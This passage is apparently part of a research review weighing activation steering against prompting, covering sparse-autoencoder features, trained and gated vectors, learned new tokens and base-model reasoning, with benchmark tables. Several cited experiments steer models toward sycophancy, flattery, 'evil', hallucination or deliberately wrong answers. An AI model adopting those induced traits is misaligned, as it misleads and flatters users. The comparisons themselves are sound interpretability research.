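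On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA, the light fine-tuning method, had done in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested prompting, the simplest baseline, and the features were still not fully competitive with a prompt that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same tag, although the paper's title says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Only the comparison with prompting uses the same concepts for both methods, since the LoRA scores come from AxBench's original concepts, which are often much more awkward than "baseball". Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with the original descriptions. The method steered Llama-3.1-8B poorly.

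The features nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of their remaining deficit comes from damage to the rest of the answer. With a feature for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. With an ornithology feature clamped, it began a history of Walt Disney with a "rather plain, mousey-looking bird". Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage and consider it more useful for research than for products.

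Better labels didn't remove the bias in scoring. When the "training" feature filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. It also gave the "spain" feature 0 for a code comment in Spanish. Both features had a clear effect, but the judge scored them against their labels. The study shows that features steer better than AxBench suggested, but its targets still have names. A fair test of a target without a name would give steering and prompting the same examples and score the outputs without a description, for instance with a program or with ratings from the person whose taste is the target.

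### Having a model write the description

A target that a person finds hard to describe may be easy for a language model to describe. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, go through a user's past texts and measure how much each word depends on who wrote it:

Δ = log p(word | the user's other texts) − log p(word | no other texts)

If a word in a review has a probability of 0.02 given the user's other reviews and 0.005 without them, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4. They keep the words with a high Δ, turn them into a coherent description of the user's preferences, and steer with that description instead of the user's full texts. They report that this improved both steering methods they tried.

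This counts against the claim that style needs steering, because the description could go straight into a prompt. One of the two methods, Context Steering, compares the model's output scores with and without the user's texts in the prompt and amplifies the difference, without changing the activations. *From Words to Widgets* does much the same with a phrase such as "be formal". So if a prompt of examples has too weak an effect, a developer can strengthen it without building a vector.

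### Teaching the model a new word

A prompt can also convey a concept that no existing word expresses. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer. Each training example pairs a request ending in "Give me a ~word answer" with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. After training, the new word works in ordinary prompts.

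They then asked Gemma-3-4B 12 questions about what its new words meant and had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the replies into an instruction. For comparison, they also put ten training examples in a prompt. Each figure is the percentage of the gap between Gemma's default behaviour and the training examples that a method closed. A figure above 100 means the method overshot.

| Concept | Learned word | Written description | Ten examples | Ten examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
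|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| Frequent "like" | 103 | 32 | 13 | 140 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 30 | 109 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 67 | 110 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 49 | 41 |
| Average | 100 | 87 | 46 | 96 |

The small model learned little from ten examples, while the larger one learned nearly everything except how to give wrong answers. Many studies that find steering beats examples use small models, so their results may reflect the limits of those models more than the limits of prompting.

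The written descriptions are less accurate than their average suggests, and a description can be usable even if it gets part of the concept wrong. The description for wrong answers is an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, which produces nonsense instead of plausible errors. The description for frequent use of "like" includes the word as an informal filler but opens with an instruction to use a solitary, introspective tone.

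A prompt may still reach a target that people can't find words for, because a model can suggest words that would not occur to a person. When asked for synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

However, all five concepts in the table have easy names. Hewitt and colleagues also tested one that doesn't, which they call "likely". An answer counts as likely if a stronger Gemini model assigns it a higher average probability than a reference answer. They trained words for likely, short and numerical answers together, and compared them with prompts containing five examples. The table below shows the share of answers that met each criterion.

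| Request | Method | Short | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Five examples | 0.473 | 0.281 |
| Likely | Learned word | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Short | Five examples | 0.922 | 0.523 |
| Short | Learned word | 0.736 | 0.722 |
| Numerical and likely | Five examples | 0.062 | 0.109 |
| Numerical and likely | Learned word | 0.039 | 0.244 |

The learned word for "likely" had a success rate of 0.667, against 0.281 for the examples. This gap may not show that training can convey a target that a few examples can't, because "likely" may mostly amount to "short", which anyone can ask for. The word for "short" produced likely answers even more often, at 0.722, and five examples of short answers did much better than five examples of likely ones. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the model wasn't just shortening its answers, because few were short when they asked for answers that were both numerical and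 likely. But the share of likely answers also fell to 0.244 in that test, as one would expect if brevity largely explained the earlier success.

They didn't test a steering vector, which might have done as well. Both methods learn a list of numbers from examples and require access to the model's internals. The advantage of the learned word is that it can be used in a sentence. With training on varied phrasings, it closed 96% of the gap in prompts that named one concept, and it scored 89% when the prompt asked for the opposite and 76% when it asked for two concepts at once. A developer can get the opposite with a vector by subtracting it, but has to set that up outside the conversation.

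To capture an author's style or a user's taste, it is sensible to put the texts into a prompt for a capable model first, then have a model describe them, and train a new word or a vector only if both fall short. Steering is harder to replace when developers find the direction before they have any example of the behaviour. Nobody can write a prompt for a behaviour they haven't thought of, but clamping an unlabelled feature can reveal one. Once the steered model has produced a few dozen outputs, they can serve as examples in a prompt or as training data for a new word. If neither reproduces the behaviour, the developer has a practical reason to keep using the vector.

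## Does steering need fewer examples than prompting, and can it outdo the prompts it is built from?

Researchers who say that steering needs little data are usually comparing it with fine-tuning. Steering can't in general need fewer examples than prompting, because an instruction needs none. It could need fewer only when the prompt also relies on examples, as it does when people can't describe the target.

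AxBench's data allow a fair comparison with fine-tuning because RePS can train either a vector or LoRA on the same 72 answers expressing each concept. In the layer-20 results collected in *Steer Like the LLM*, the vector scores lower than LoRA on the 2B Gemma model (0.606 versus 0.793) but higher on the 9B one (0.892 versus 0.631). The prompt beats the vector on both models without using any of the training answers.

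*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) reports that a pair of learned input vectors outperformed LoRA with orders of magnitude fewer parameters. Having fewer parameters saves storage, but it doesn't mean the vectors needed fewer examples.

### How many examples a vector needs

A difference in means is the best single vector in one specific sense. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that it minimises the average of

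‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

over all contrast pairs, where h₊ and h₋ are the two activations in a pair. The slope of this average with respect to v is 2v minus twice the average difference, so it reaches zero when v equals the average difference. With few pairs, however, the average still contains much that is peculiar to those pairs.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how quickly the averaged steering vector stabilises as more pairs are added. For each of 36 behaviours, the study computed a vector from 500 pairs on Llama-2-7B-Chat and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

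A simple model gives an idea of what fewer pairs can do. Suppose each pair's difference is the true vector plus independent noise, and s is the noise's average squared length divided by the true vector's squared length. The average of n pairs then has a cosine similarity with the true vector of about

1 / √(1 + s/n)

If a behaviour only just reaches a similarity of 0.9 with 100 pairs, s is about 23. The similarity would then be 0.75 with 30 pairs, 0.55 with 10 and 0.20 with one. This agrees with *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely.

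A researcher can avoid the averaging by training a vector on a single example, adjusting it until the model gives the wanted answer to one prompt. Because the vector has thousands of numbers, many different vectors would produce that answer, and some of them would work only on that prompt. The researcher therefore has to test the vector on other prompts to find out whether it works more generally.

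More examples make a vector stable but don't guarantee that it works. Braun and colleagues used 250 examples for each of the 36 behaviours, and steering still moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours and was highest where the differences within the contrast pairs pointed in many directions. For those behaviours, averaging more pairs gives a more precise estimate of a vector that still suits few of the individual cases.

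Building a vector from more examples can still make higher coefficients usable, as Bas and Novak found in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025). But a large dataset doesn't always make a vector general. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a vector trained on 48,000 examples of a numerical task predicted new examples of the same kind moderately well (R² of 0.39) but failed on perturbed inputs, where a model with trained weights did better.

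### Few-shot prompts with similar data

*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) compared several steering methods with a few-shot prompt. It used seven sets of two-choice questions, on subjects such as sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and counted how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the higher score to the answer showing the target behaviour. The last column is the average over the seven sets.

| Method | Examples | Accuracy (%) |
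|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 62 |
| Few-shot prompt | 10 | 56 |
| Difference in means | 50 pairs | 72 |
| Trained vector | 50 pairs | 69 |
| COLD-FD | 50 pairs | 84 |

COLD-FD, the stronger of two methods that Sharma and Trivedi introduce, imitates one step of fine-tuning without changing the model permanently. It calculates how the weights θ would have to change to make the example answers more likely, runs the model with its normal weights and with very slightly altered ones, and scales up the difference in activations:

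h′ = h − (η / εN) [h(θ + εg) − h(θ)]

Here g is the sum of the loss gradients over the N examples, ε is a tiny number and η sets the strength of the push. The push is different for every input, unlike a difference in means.

The comparison with prompting is less fair than it looks in the table. The prompt had only 10 examples because 50 didn't fit in Llama 2's context window. The model also did worse with ten examples than with none on four of the seven sets, and Sharma and Trivedi didn't test an instruction naming the behaviour. An old 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to few-shot prompting, given how much more Gemini 2.5 Flash learned from ten examples than a small Gemma model did in Hewitt and colleagues' tests.

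The steering gains also shrank when Llama had to write text instead of choosing an answer. Averaged over the same seven behaviours, a judge's rating rose from 2.9 out of 10 without steering to 3.0 with a difference in means and 3.5 with COLD-FD. Sharma and Trivedi suggest that examples of written answers would help, since the vectors came from multiple-choice questions. They claim to need up to 50 times fewer examples than other steering methods, but this doesn't show that steering needs fewer examples than a prompt.

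Other researchers treat the few-shot prompt as the standard to match. A task vector is an activation that researchers record while a model processes worked examples, such as pairs of opposites, and then insert when the model is given a new question without the examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if it beats a prompt without examples and comes close to one with them. Researchers usually extract task vectors to avoid processing the examples again for each question, as *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) explains. Reusing the examples this way takes less computation, but someone still has to supply them.

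### Prompting as a change in activations

Task vectors, like many of the steering vectors in earlier sections, come from prompted models. Stolfo and colleagues compared requests with and without an instruction, and Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of models prompted to play a role. If the prompt already produces the behaviour, a vector computed from the prompt's effects looks like an imperfect copy.

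*Steer Like the LLM*, by Heyman and Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs, examines what such a vector copies. Let x be a plain request, x′ the same request with an instruction to be sycophantic, and y′ the answer that the model writes to x′. They run the model over the words of y′ twice, once after each request, and subtract the activations at every token i:

Δᵢ = h(x′, y′ up to i) − h(x, y′ up to i)

Adding Δᵢ to the unprompted activation gives exactly the prompted one. In this sense, prompting is also a form of activation steering, in which the model computes a new Δᵢ for each token.

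An ordinary steering vector would reproduce this push at a given layer if Δᵢ always had the same direction and length. A constant direction is plausible if the model represents sycophancy as a direction, but the length varies. In the sycophancy examples, the push was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. It tended to be strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn either sycophantic or neutral. A fixed vector pushes equally hard at every token, including those in the middle of a phrase, where there may be nothing left to decide.

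Their remedy is Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), which lets the activation determine how hard to push:

h′ = h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · v

The middle term is a gate, whose parameters w and b are trained along with the steering vector v. Suppose w = (1, 0), b = −1, v = (3, 4) and α = 1. For h = (2, 1), the gate is 2 − 1 = 1, so the method adds all of v and gives (5, 5). For h = (0.5, 2), 0.5 − 1 is negative, so the gate is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

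PSR can act at one layer or at every layer. The single-layer version can't fully replace a prompt because it has the same limit that Cai and colleagues described for ordinary steering vectors.

### Learning only from the prompt's successes

To collect training data for a personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte sampled 10 answers to each combination of 20 questions and five instructions, for a total of 1,000. They had a judge model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discarded any that scored below half on either, so the method learns from answers where the prompt worked.

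They tried two training goals. One was to match the prompted activations as closely as possible, and the other was to make the prompted answer likely, regardless of the activations along the way. In both, they set α to the judge's score for the trait, so that the model would learn a stronger push from answers that expressed the trait more strongly.

The first benchmark covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each steering method until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. Every steering method in the table except the difference in means was trained to match activations.

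| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector without a gate, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors without a gate, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At equal coherence, PSR at all layers beats the prompt on every model, though only by about a point on the two Llama models. The gate helps considerably when one layer is steered but makes little difference when all layers are. Without the gate, steering is uniform across tokens, but later layers seem to redistribute its effect to the relevant ones. Most of the improvement over a difference in means therefore comes from training the vectors and using many layers.

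The paper also says that single-layer PSR beats the prompt on two of the models, in a comparison that lets the coherence of the steered answers fall to 80. When coherence is held at the prompt's level, single-layer PSR is at least 10 points behind the prompt on all three models.

The second benchmark used 12 kinds of formatting instruction from IFEval, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas. For this benchmark, the PSR versions were trained to make successful answers likely, which in most cases worked better than training them to match activations. The table gives compliance in per cent.

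| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues' vectors | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt and PSR, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

PSR alone roughly ties with the prompt on the three weaker models and does clearly worse on Gemma-2-9B. Some of the instructions contain a detail that changes from request to request, such as the number of sections, and a single vector can't represent it. With those instructions excluded, PSR at all layers beats the prompt by 5 to 11 points on the three weaker models, but on Gemma-2-9B it still scores lower, at 78.1 against the prompt's 85.4.

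The last row is more useful to a developer. Adding PSR to the prompt raised compliance by 7 to 24 points, so the prompt alone had not moved the models far enough. Coherence fell by 6 points on Mistral and by 4 or less on the other models.

On AxBench, PSR at all layers scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for the prompt. PSR expressed the concepts more strongly, but its answers were less relevant to the user's request. On the 2B model, it scored 1.43 out of 2 for relevance, compared with 1.76 for the prompt.

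This benchmark doesn't show a vector outdoing the prompt it came from, because the training answers came from a stronger model. PSR was trained on 72 of those answers for each concept, while the prompt was the single untuned one described in the first section. A few-shot prompt containing some of the same answers would be a fairer comparison.

### Where in the text to record activations

PSR selects which tokens to steer, but researchers also have to choose which tokens to compute the vector from. They often average over text that shows the target behaviour, such as answers full of emoji. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that this was among the worst options they tried.

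They built vectors for 20 targets, including words such as "coffee", styles such as anger, and refusal. They computed each vector from the model's activations on an instruction and question without an answer, the same text with an answer, or the answer alone. They used either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. An automatic judge counted a steered output as a success if it showed the target and was still readable.

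Steering vectors taken from the last token of the unanswered question had a mean success rate of 47.6% across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Vectors averaged over the answer's tokens alone had a rate of 19.8%, even though the answer contained the target behaviour and the question didn't. AxBench's difference in means also came from texts that already contained the concept, which may be another reason for its low score.

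Ye and colleagues conclude that the best signal comes from just before the model produces the behaviour. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, where the behaviour is over once the answer appears. Vectors from the token before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included the answer. For the same reason, Venhoff and colleagues had started recording one token before each backtracking passage.

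Averaging over a question and its answer can still work because the average includes some of the useful signal. During an emoji-heavy answer, for example, the model is also preparing the next emoji. When Ye and colleagues tested this by removing the direction they had found at the point before the behaviour, the success rate of the averaged vectors fell from 52.1% to 30.5% on Gemma, from 23.1% to 14.9% on Llama and from 52.7% to 33.4% on Qwen.

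The activation before the behaviour also reflects the question and the wording of the answer so far. To isolate the target, Ye and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same ending. For the target "dog", the full prompt has an instruction, three examples and an unfinished answer about feeling "less stressed with my". The second prompt has only the last question and the unfinished answer. In what they call tail subtraction, they subtracted the second prompt's activation from the full prompt's to remove what the two share. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for vectors made by simple averaging.

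| Model | No subtraction | Ordinary contrast | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.8 | 60.1 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 34.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6 | 58.4 | 72.5 |

The absolute rates are probably too high, because Ye and colleagues report the best result over many layers and strengths. When they chose these settings on separate questions, vectors built from sources without an answer still beat vectors built from the answer alone. The study shows how to build a better vector, but it doesn't show whether that vector can beat the prompts it is built from. The best vectors come from prompts that ask for the behaviour outright, and Ye and colleagues didn't test leaving that instruction in the prompt.

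Braun and colleagues found much less difference between sources. They built vectors from prompts with and without instructions, five examples, and an appended answer, and no version clearly steered better than the others. Their test measured only the model's preference between two short answers, so it may have missed differences that appear in longer text.

### What a vector gains and what it inherits

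A steering vector can outperform the prompts it is built from in three ways, the simplest of which is filtering. Leaving out failed answers gives a cleaner vector, because they dilute it in the same way as the unreliable passages that Zhuang and colleagues removed.

Averaging over several prompts removes some of the effects of their wording, so a vector trained on five instructions can keep what they have in common. The effects of wording can be large. Braun and colleagues found cosine similarities as low as 0.07 between vectors from the same questions but different kinds of prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* found that, from layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, differently worded instructions for sycophancy produced activations that differed more from each other than PSR's activations did from the prompted ones.

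By amplifying steering, a developer can get a stronger effect than the prompt it was built from produced. The best evidence is that adding PSR to a prompt on IFEval raised compliance above what the prompt achieved alone.

Prompting can also gain the first of these advantages. A developer could apply the same filter to the prompt by sampling several answers and keeping one that the judge approves. If the prompt succeeds 60% of the time, at least one of three independent answers would succeed 94% of the time. In practice, the answers to a difficult request may all fail in the same way, and generating three takes three times as much compute. PSR does its filtering only once, during training. Heyman and Vandeputte didn't compare PSR with filtered prompting, or report how the best of their five instructions would have done alone.

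A vector also inherits the faults of the answers it is trained on. The filter leaves no examples if the prompt never succeeds, and only clumsy ones if every success is clumsy. On IFEval, when fewer than 20 coherent successes remained for an instruction, Heyman and Vandeputte filled the training set with the most coherent of the others. The judge's errors also affect the vector, since a judge that gives high scores to exaggerated sycophancy will select exaggerated examples.

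Each PSR model handles one instruction. *Steer Like the LLM* states that the method doesn't yet replace a full system prompt, which may contain dozens of instructions with exceptions and changing details. When a model often fails to follow one instruction, it makes more sense to keep that instruction in the prompt and add the vector.

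## Does steering beat prompting on base models?

Base models seem ideal for steering because they often fail to follow instructions. They only continue text, so given the prompt "Write a poem about rain in lowercase", they may produce another exercise, because such sentences often appear in lists of exercises. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes base models that repeat the question, invent further questions or add background. When the models do answer, the answer is often incoherent or unhelpful.

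A developer can avoid much of this by writing a document that the wanted text would naturally continue. For example, the prompt can show three titles, each followed by a poem in lowercase, and end with a fourth title. Beating a bare instruction on a base model is therefore weak evidence that steering works better than prompting. Steering should have to beat a few-shot prompt or a well-framed document.

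### How good a base model's prompt can be

Lin and colleagues wrote one such prompt, called URIAL, to make base models act like assistants. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with sample answers. Each answer addresses the question in a friendly way, lists points where that suits the question, and ends with a short summary. One question asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the sample answer is a refusal followed by better advice. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request.

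GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful requests on safety. The table gives the average score on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, request in a simple template | 2.90 | not reported | 3.33 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
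| Instruction-tuned version | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

With three examples, two of the base models scored higher than their tuned versions. How the examples are written matters a great deal. On Llama-2-7B, examples in a plain style scored only 3.18, so a study that beats a hastily written few-shot prompt hasn't shown that its method beats few-shot prompting in general. The scores may overrate URIAL, since its examples copy the polite, well-organised style that GPT-4 tends to produce itself. Lin and colleagues also still expect tuning to be necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

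They also suggest why so little text is enough. They checked how the base model ranked each token in answers written by the tuned Llama-2-7B. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements involved stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", and they were most common early in the answer. Once examples have established how an answer opens, the base model can produce much of the rest unaided.

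### Activation Addition

The early case for steering came from base models too. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, Activation Addition, needs a single contrast pair, which can be as short as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the two prompts to the same number of tokens, record the activations at one layer, and subtract them position by position:

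h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α [hᵢ("Love") − hᵢ("Hate")]

The addition directly affects only the first few tokens of the user's prompt and influences later tokens through attention. Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, put wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

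Turner and colleagues found these successful examples by trying various pairs, and they showed the most compelling of three completions for each. They also list failures, including a "Love" vector that did nothing useful unless they subtracted "Hate", and a vector built from a rule about screaming after the word "goose", which produced broken text. A few-shot prompt could include examples of that rule being applied at the right moments.

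Turner and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that prompting leaves some of a model's abilities unused. In an example they did not test, a model is trained on the writings of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may be capable of both eloquence and mathematics, but it correctly treats eloquent mathematics as improbable because nobody in its training data combined them. There may be no prompt that produces it, while steering might activate both abilities at once. The argument shows how an accurate predictor could have an ability that prompts don't bring out, but it assumes that the model can't combine two qualities when a document calls for both. A prompt could call for both by introducing a proof as the work of a poet who had taken up mathematics.

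Two tests compare steering with prompting on OPT, an older base model from Meta. In one, the model continued 1,000 openings that can lead to toxic text, and lower toxicity is better. In the other, it continued film reviews and had to reverse their sentiment.

| Method | Toxicity | Reviews turned negative | Reviews turned positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.134 | 17.5% | 44.5% |
| Prompt | 0.200 | 30.7% | 36.5% |
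| Activation Addition | 0.112 | 43.2% | 56.4% |

Steering does best in all three columns, but the prompt can't have been a good one, because it made the model more toxic than no prompt at all and turned fewer reviews positive. The comparison is also flawed because Turner and colleagues reused the prompting result for toxicity from an earlier paper, which sampled from every possible token. Their own runs sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 30% of the probability. That alone makes text more fluent, and it may explain why the prompted text scored 54.3 for disfluency and the steered text 13.8. The prompted text was just as disfluent on the reviews, which suggests the same problem there.

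A second comparison used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The wedding vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged on others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity by 11% on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13.2% on the others. This is decent evidence that the vector does something other than insert a word. But the comparison is a poor test of prompting, because ordinary documents rarely begin with a stray noun, so we shouldn't expect a base model to treat one as a topic.

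### Vectors computed from instructions

Stolfo and colleagues, whose vectors against single words came up earlier, did most of their work on four instruction-tuned models and then moved some of the vectors to base models. They pair each request with the same request plus an instruction, such as "ensuring the output is valid JSON", and take the difference in means at the last token. For format instructions, the activation itself determines the coefficient:

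α = z̄ − h · u

Here u is the vector scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average value of h · u on requests that contain the instruction. If u = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and z̄ = 5, then h · u = 2 and α = 3. The steered activation is (3.8, 3.4), which extends 5 along u. An activation that already extends that far does not change.

The format test used 163 requests from IFEval, with rules about features such as capitals, commas, bullet points and the language of the answer. When the prompt left the instruction out, the models satisfied it about 10% of the time by accident and about 30% with steering. When the prompt included it, they complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and adding the vector noticeably improved compliance on two of the four models. Overall, a written instruction therefore worked much better than steering alone, except on rules about upper and lower case, where the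 vector alone worked better than the instruction alone on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B.

Steering worked better for length. A vector for brevity, computed from requests such as "The answer should be brief", shortened Phi-3's plot for a film from 324 words to 228, 203, 81 and 23 as the coefficient rose from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 40. When the prompt set a limit of one to five sentences, adding the vector improved compliance at every limit. A push towards shorter answers is almost certain to help with an upper limit, but Stolfo and colleagues also built vectors for exact numbers of sentences, and these helped significantly for four of the five numbers. Vectors for including a given word also made Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B use the word more often, whether or not the prompt asked for it.

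Adding each instruction's vector at its own layer steered Phi-3 towards two instructions at once. Compliance with both improved when a format instruction was paired with a length instruction, and when an instruction to write in lowercase was paired with one to avoid a word. This provides some of the missing direct evidence that steering can set two attributes together, though these instructions are mostly rules that a response either follows or breaks, rather than attributes that need fine adjustment.

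On average, steering reduced answer quality about as much as writing the instruction in the prompt did, but some steered answers were worse than the average suggests. With the vector for capitals, Phi-3 filled a story with near-identical sentences, and in another steered answer it listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen colonies.

### Borrowing a vector from the tuned model

Instruction tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so a direction for lowercase text may be nearly the same before and after tuning. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Format vectors from the tuned models improved the base models' compliance, with and without a written instruction, and the brevity vector from the tuned 9B model shortened the base 9B model's answers. On the 2B model, the tuned model's format vectors worked better than vectors computed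 from the base model, though Stolfo and colleagues don't claim the same for the 9B model.

A likely reason is that an instruction does not prepare a base model to follow it. At the end of the request, the base model's activations may represent that someone has mentioned lowercase, while the tuned model's represent an answer that is about to be in lowercase. Ye and colleagues found the best steering signal just before a model produces the behaviour, and a base model may never reach that point after a bare instruction. If so, a researcher could manage without the tuned model by showing the base model several answers in lowercase, recording its activations just before the next answer, and computing the vector from those.

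Stolfo and colleagues did not compare steering with a prompt that included examples. They gave the base models each request after "Q:" and let them continue after "A:". Three example answers in lowercase would give a base model about the simplest pattern to continue, and no result in the study suggests that a vector would work better.

### Making a base model reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models to reason like the reasoning models trained from them, and measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, learned by reinforcement learning. Four others learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, and QwQ-32B learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

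For each pair, they trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's sentences. Its 5 to 15 features correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they then trained a steering vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. They also trained a small network alongside the vectors to set the coefficient.

To solve a problem, both models predict each next token from the text so far. If they agree, the program keeps that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's activation, and the base model predicts again with the matching vector added. In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, this steering happens at about 5% to 12% of tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500. The last column is the gain from steering divided by the gap between the two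 models, which for the first row is (55.2 − 39.1) ÷ (58.6 − 39.1), or about 83%.

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
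| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for imitation, but that matches its results only if the average includes QwQ-32B, which was not trained purely by imitation. The average for the four models that were is 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation gives it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could also mean that their vectors failed to capture some steps the base model already has.

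Much of the improvement depends on the reasoning model, which determines at every token whether to steer and in which direction. Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn on the 1.5B and 32B pairs trained by reinforcement. The full method had recovered about 77% of the gap for these pairs on two of the problem sets. When they steered at the right moments but picked the kind of step at random, recovery fell to 20–28%. Steering at random moments recovered 28% on the larger model and made the smaller one worse. Random vectors made both models worse, so the trained vectors are also necessary.

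When the models disagree, the base model's first choice is probably wrong, and a program could use that information without a vector. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of a base model with its tuned version, about 65% of the tuned model's tokens that weren't the base model's first choice were the base model's second or third. A useful test would be to take the base model's second choice at every disagreement. If that recovered much of the gap, less of the improvement would be due to the vectors.

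The experiment also doesn't show that prompting would fail. The steered and unsteered base models received the same prompt, and Venhoff and colleagues did not compare steering with a few-shot prompt of worked solutions. Some of the base scores look too low. Qwen2.5-32B does worse on MATH500 than Qwen2.5-7B, although it is more than four times the size, which suggests that the prompt didn't bring out the larger model's ability. Better examples may also have closed part of the gap that steering recovered.

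Simpler vectors have been less effective. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, the backtracking vector did not induce backtracking in the base model, even when it came from the reasoning model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Venhoff and colleagues, because they trained their vectors to change the next token, and even those vectors achieved almost nothing on Llama-3.1-8B.

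### Who needs to steer a base model?

Steering a base model relies on a tuned version of that model to different degrees, depending on what is being changed. Turner and colleagues changed topic and sentiment without a tuned version, and Chou and colleagues changed the language without one. For formatting rules, vectors from the tuned version worked better on one of the two models. For reasoning, the tuned version has to run alongside the base model for the whole answer. The tuned version is more accurate by itself in nearly every case, so this method is useful for studying what models learn from training rather than for getting answers.

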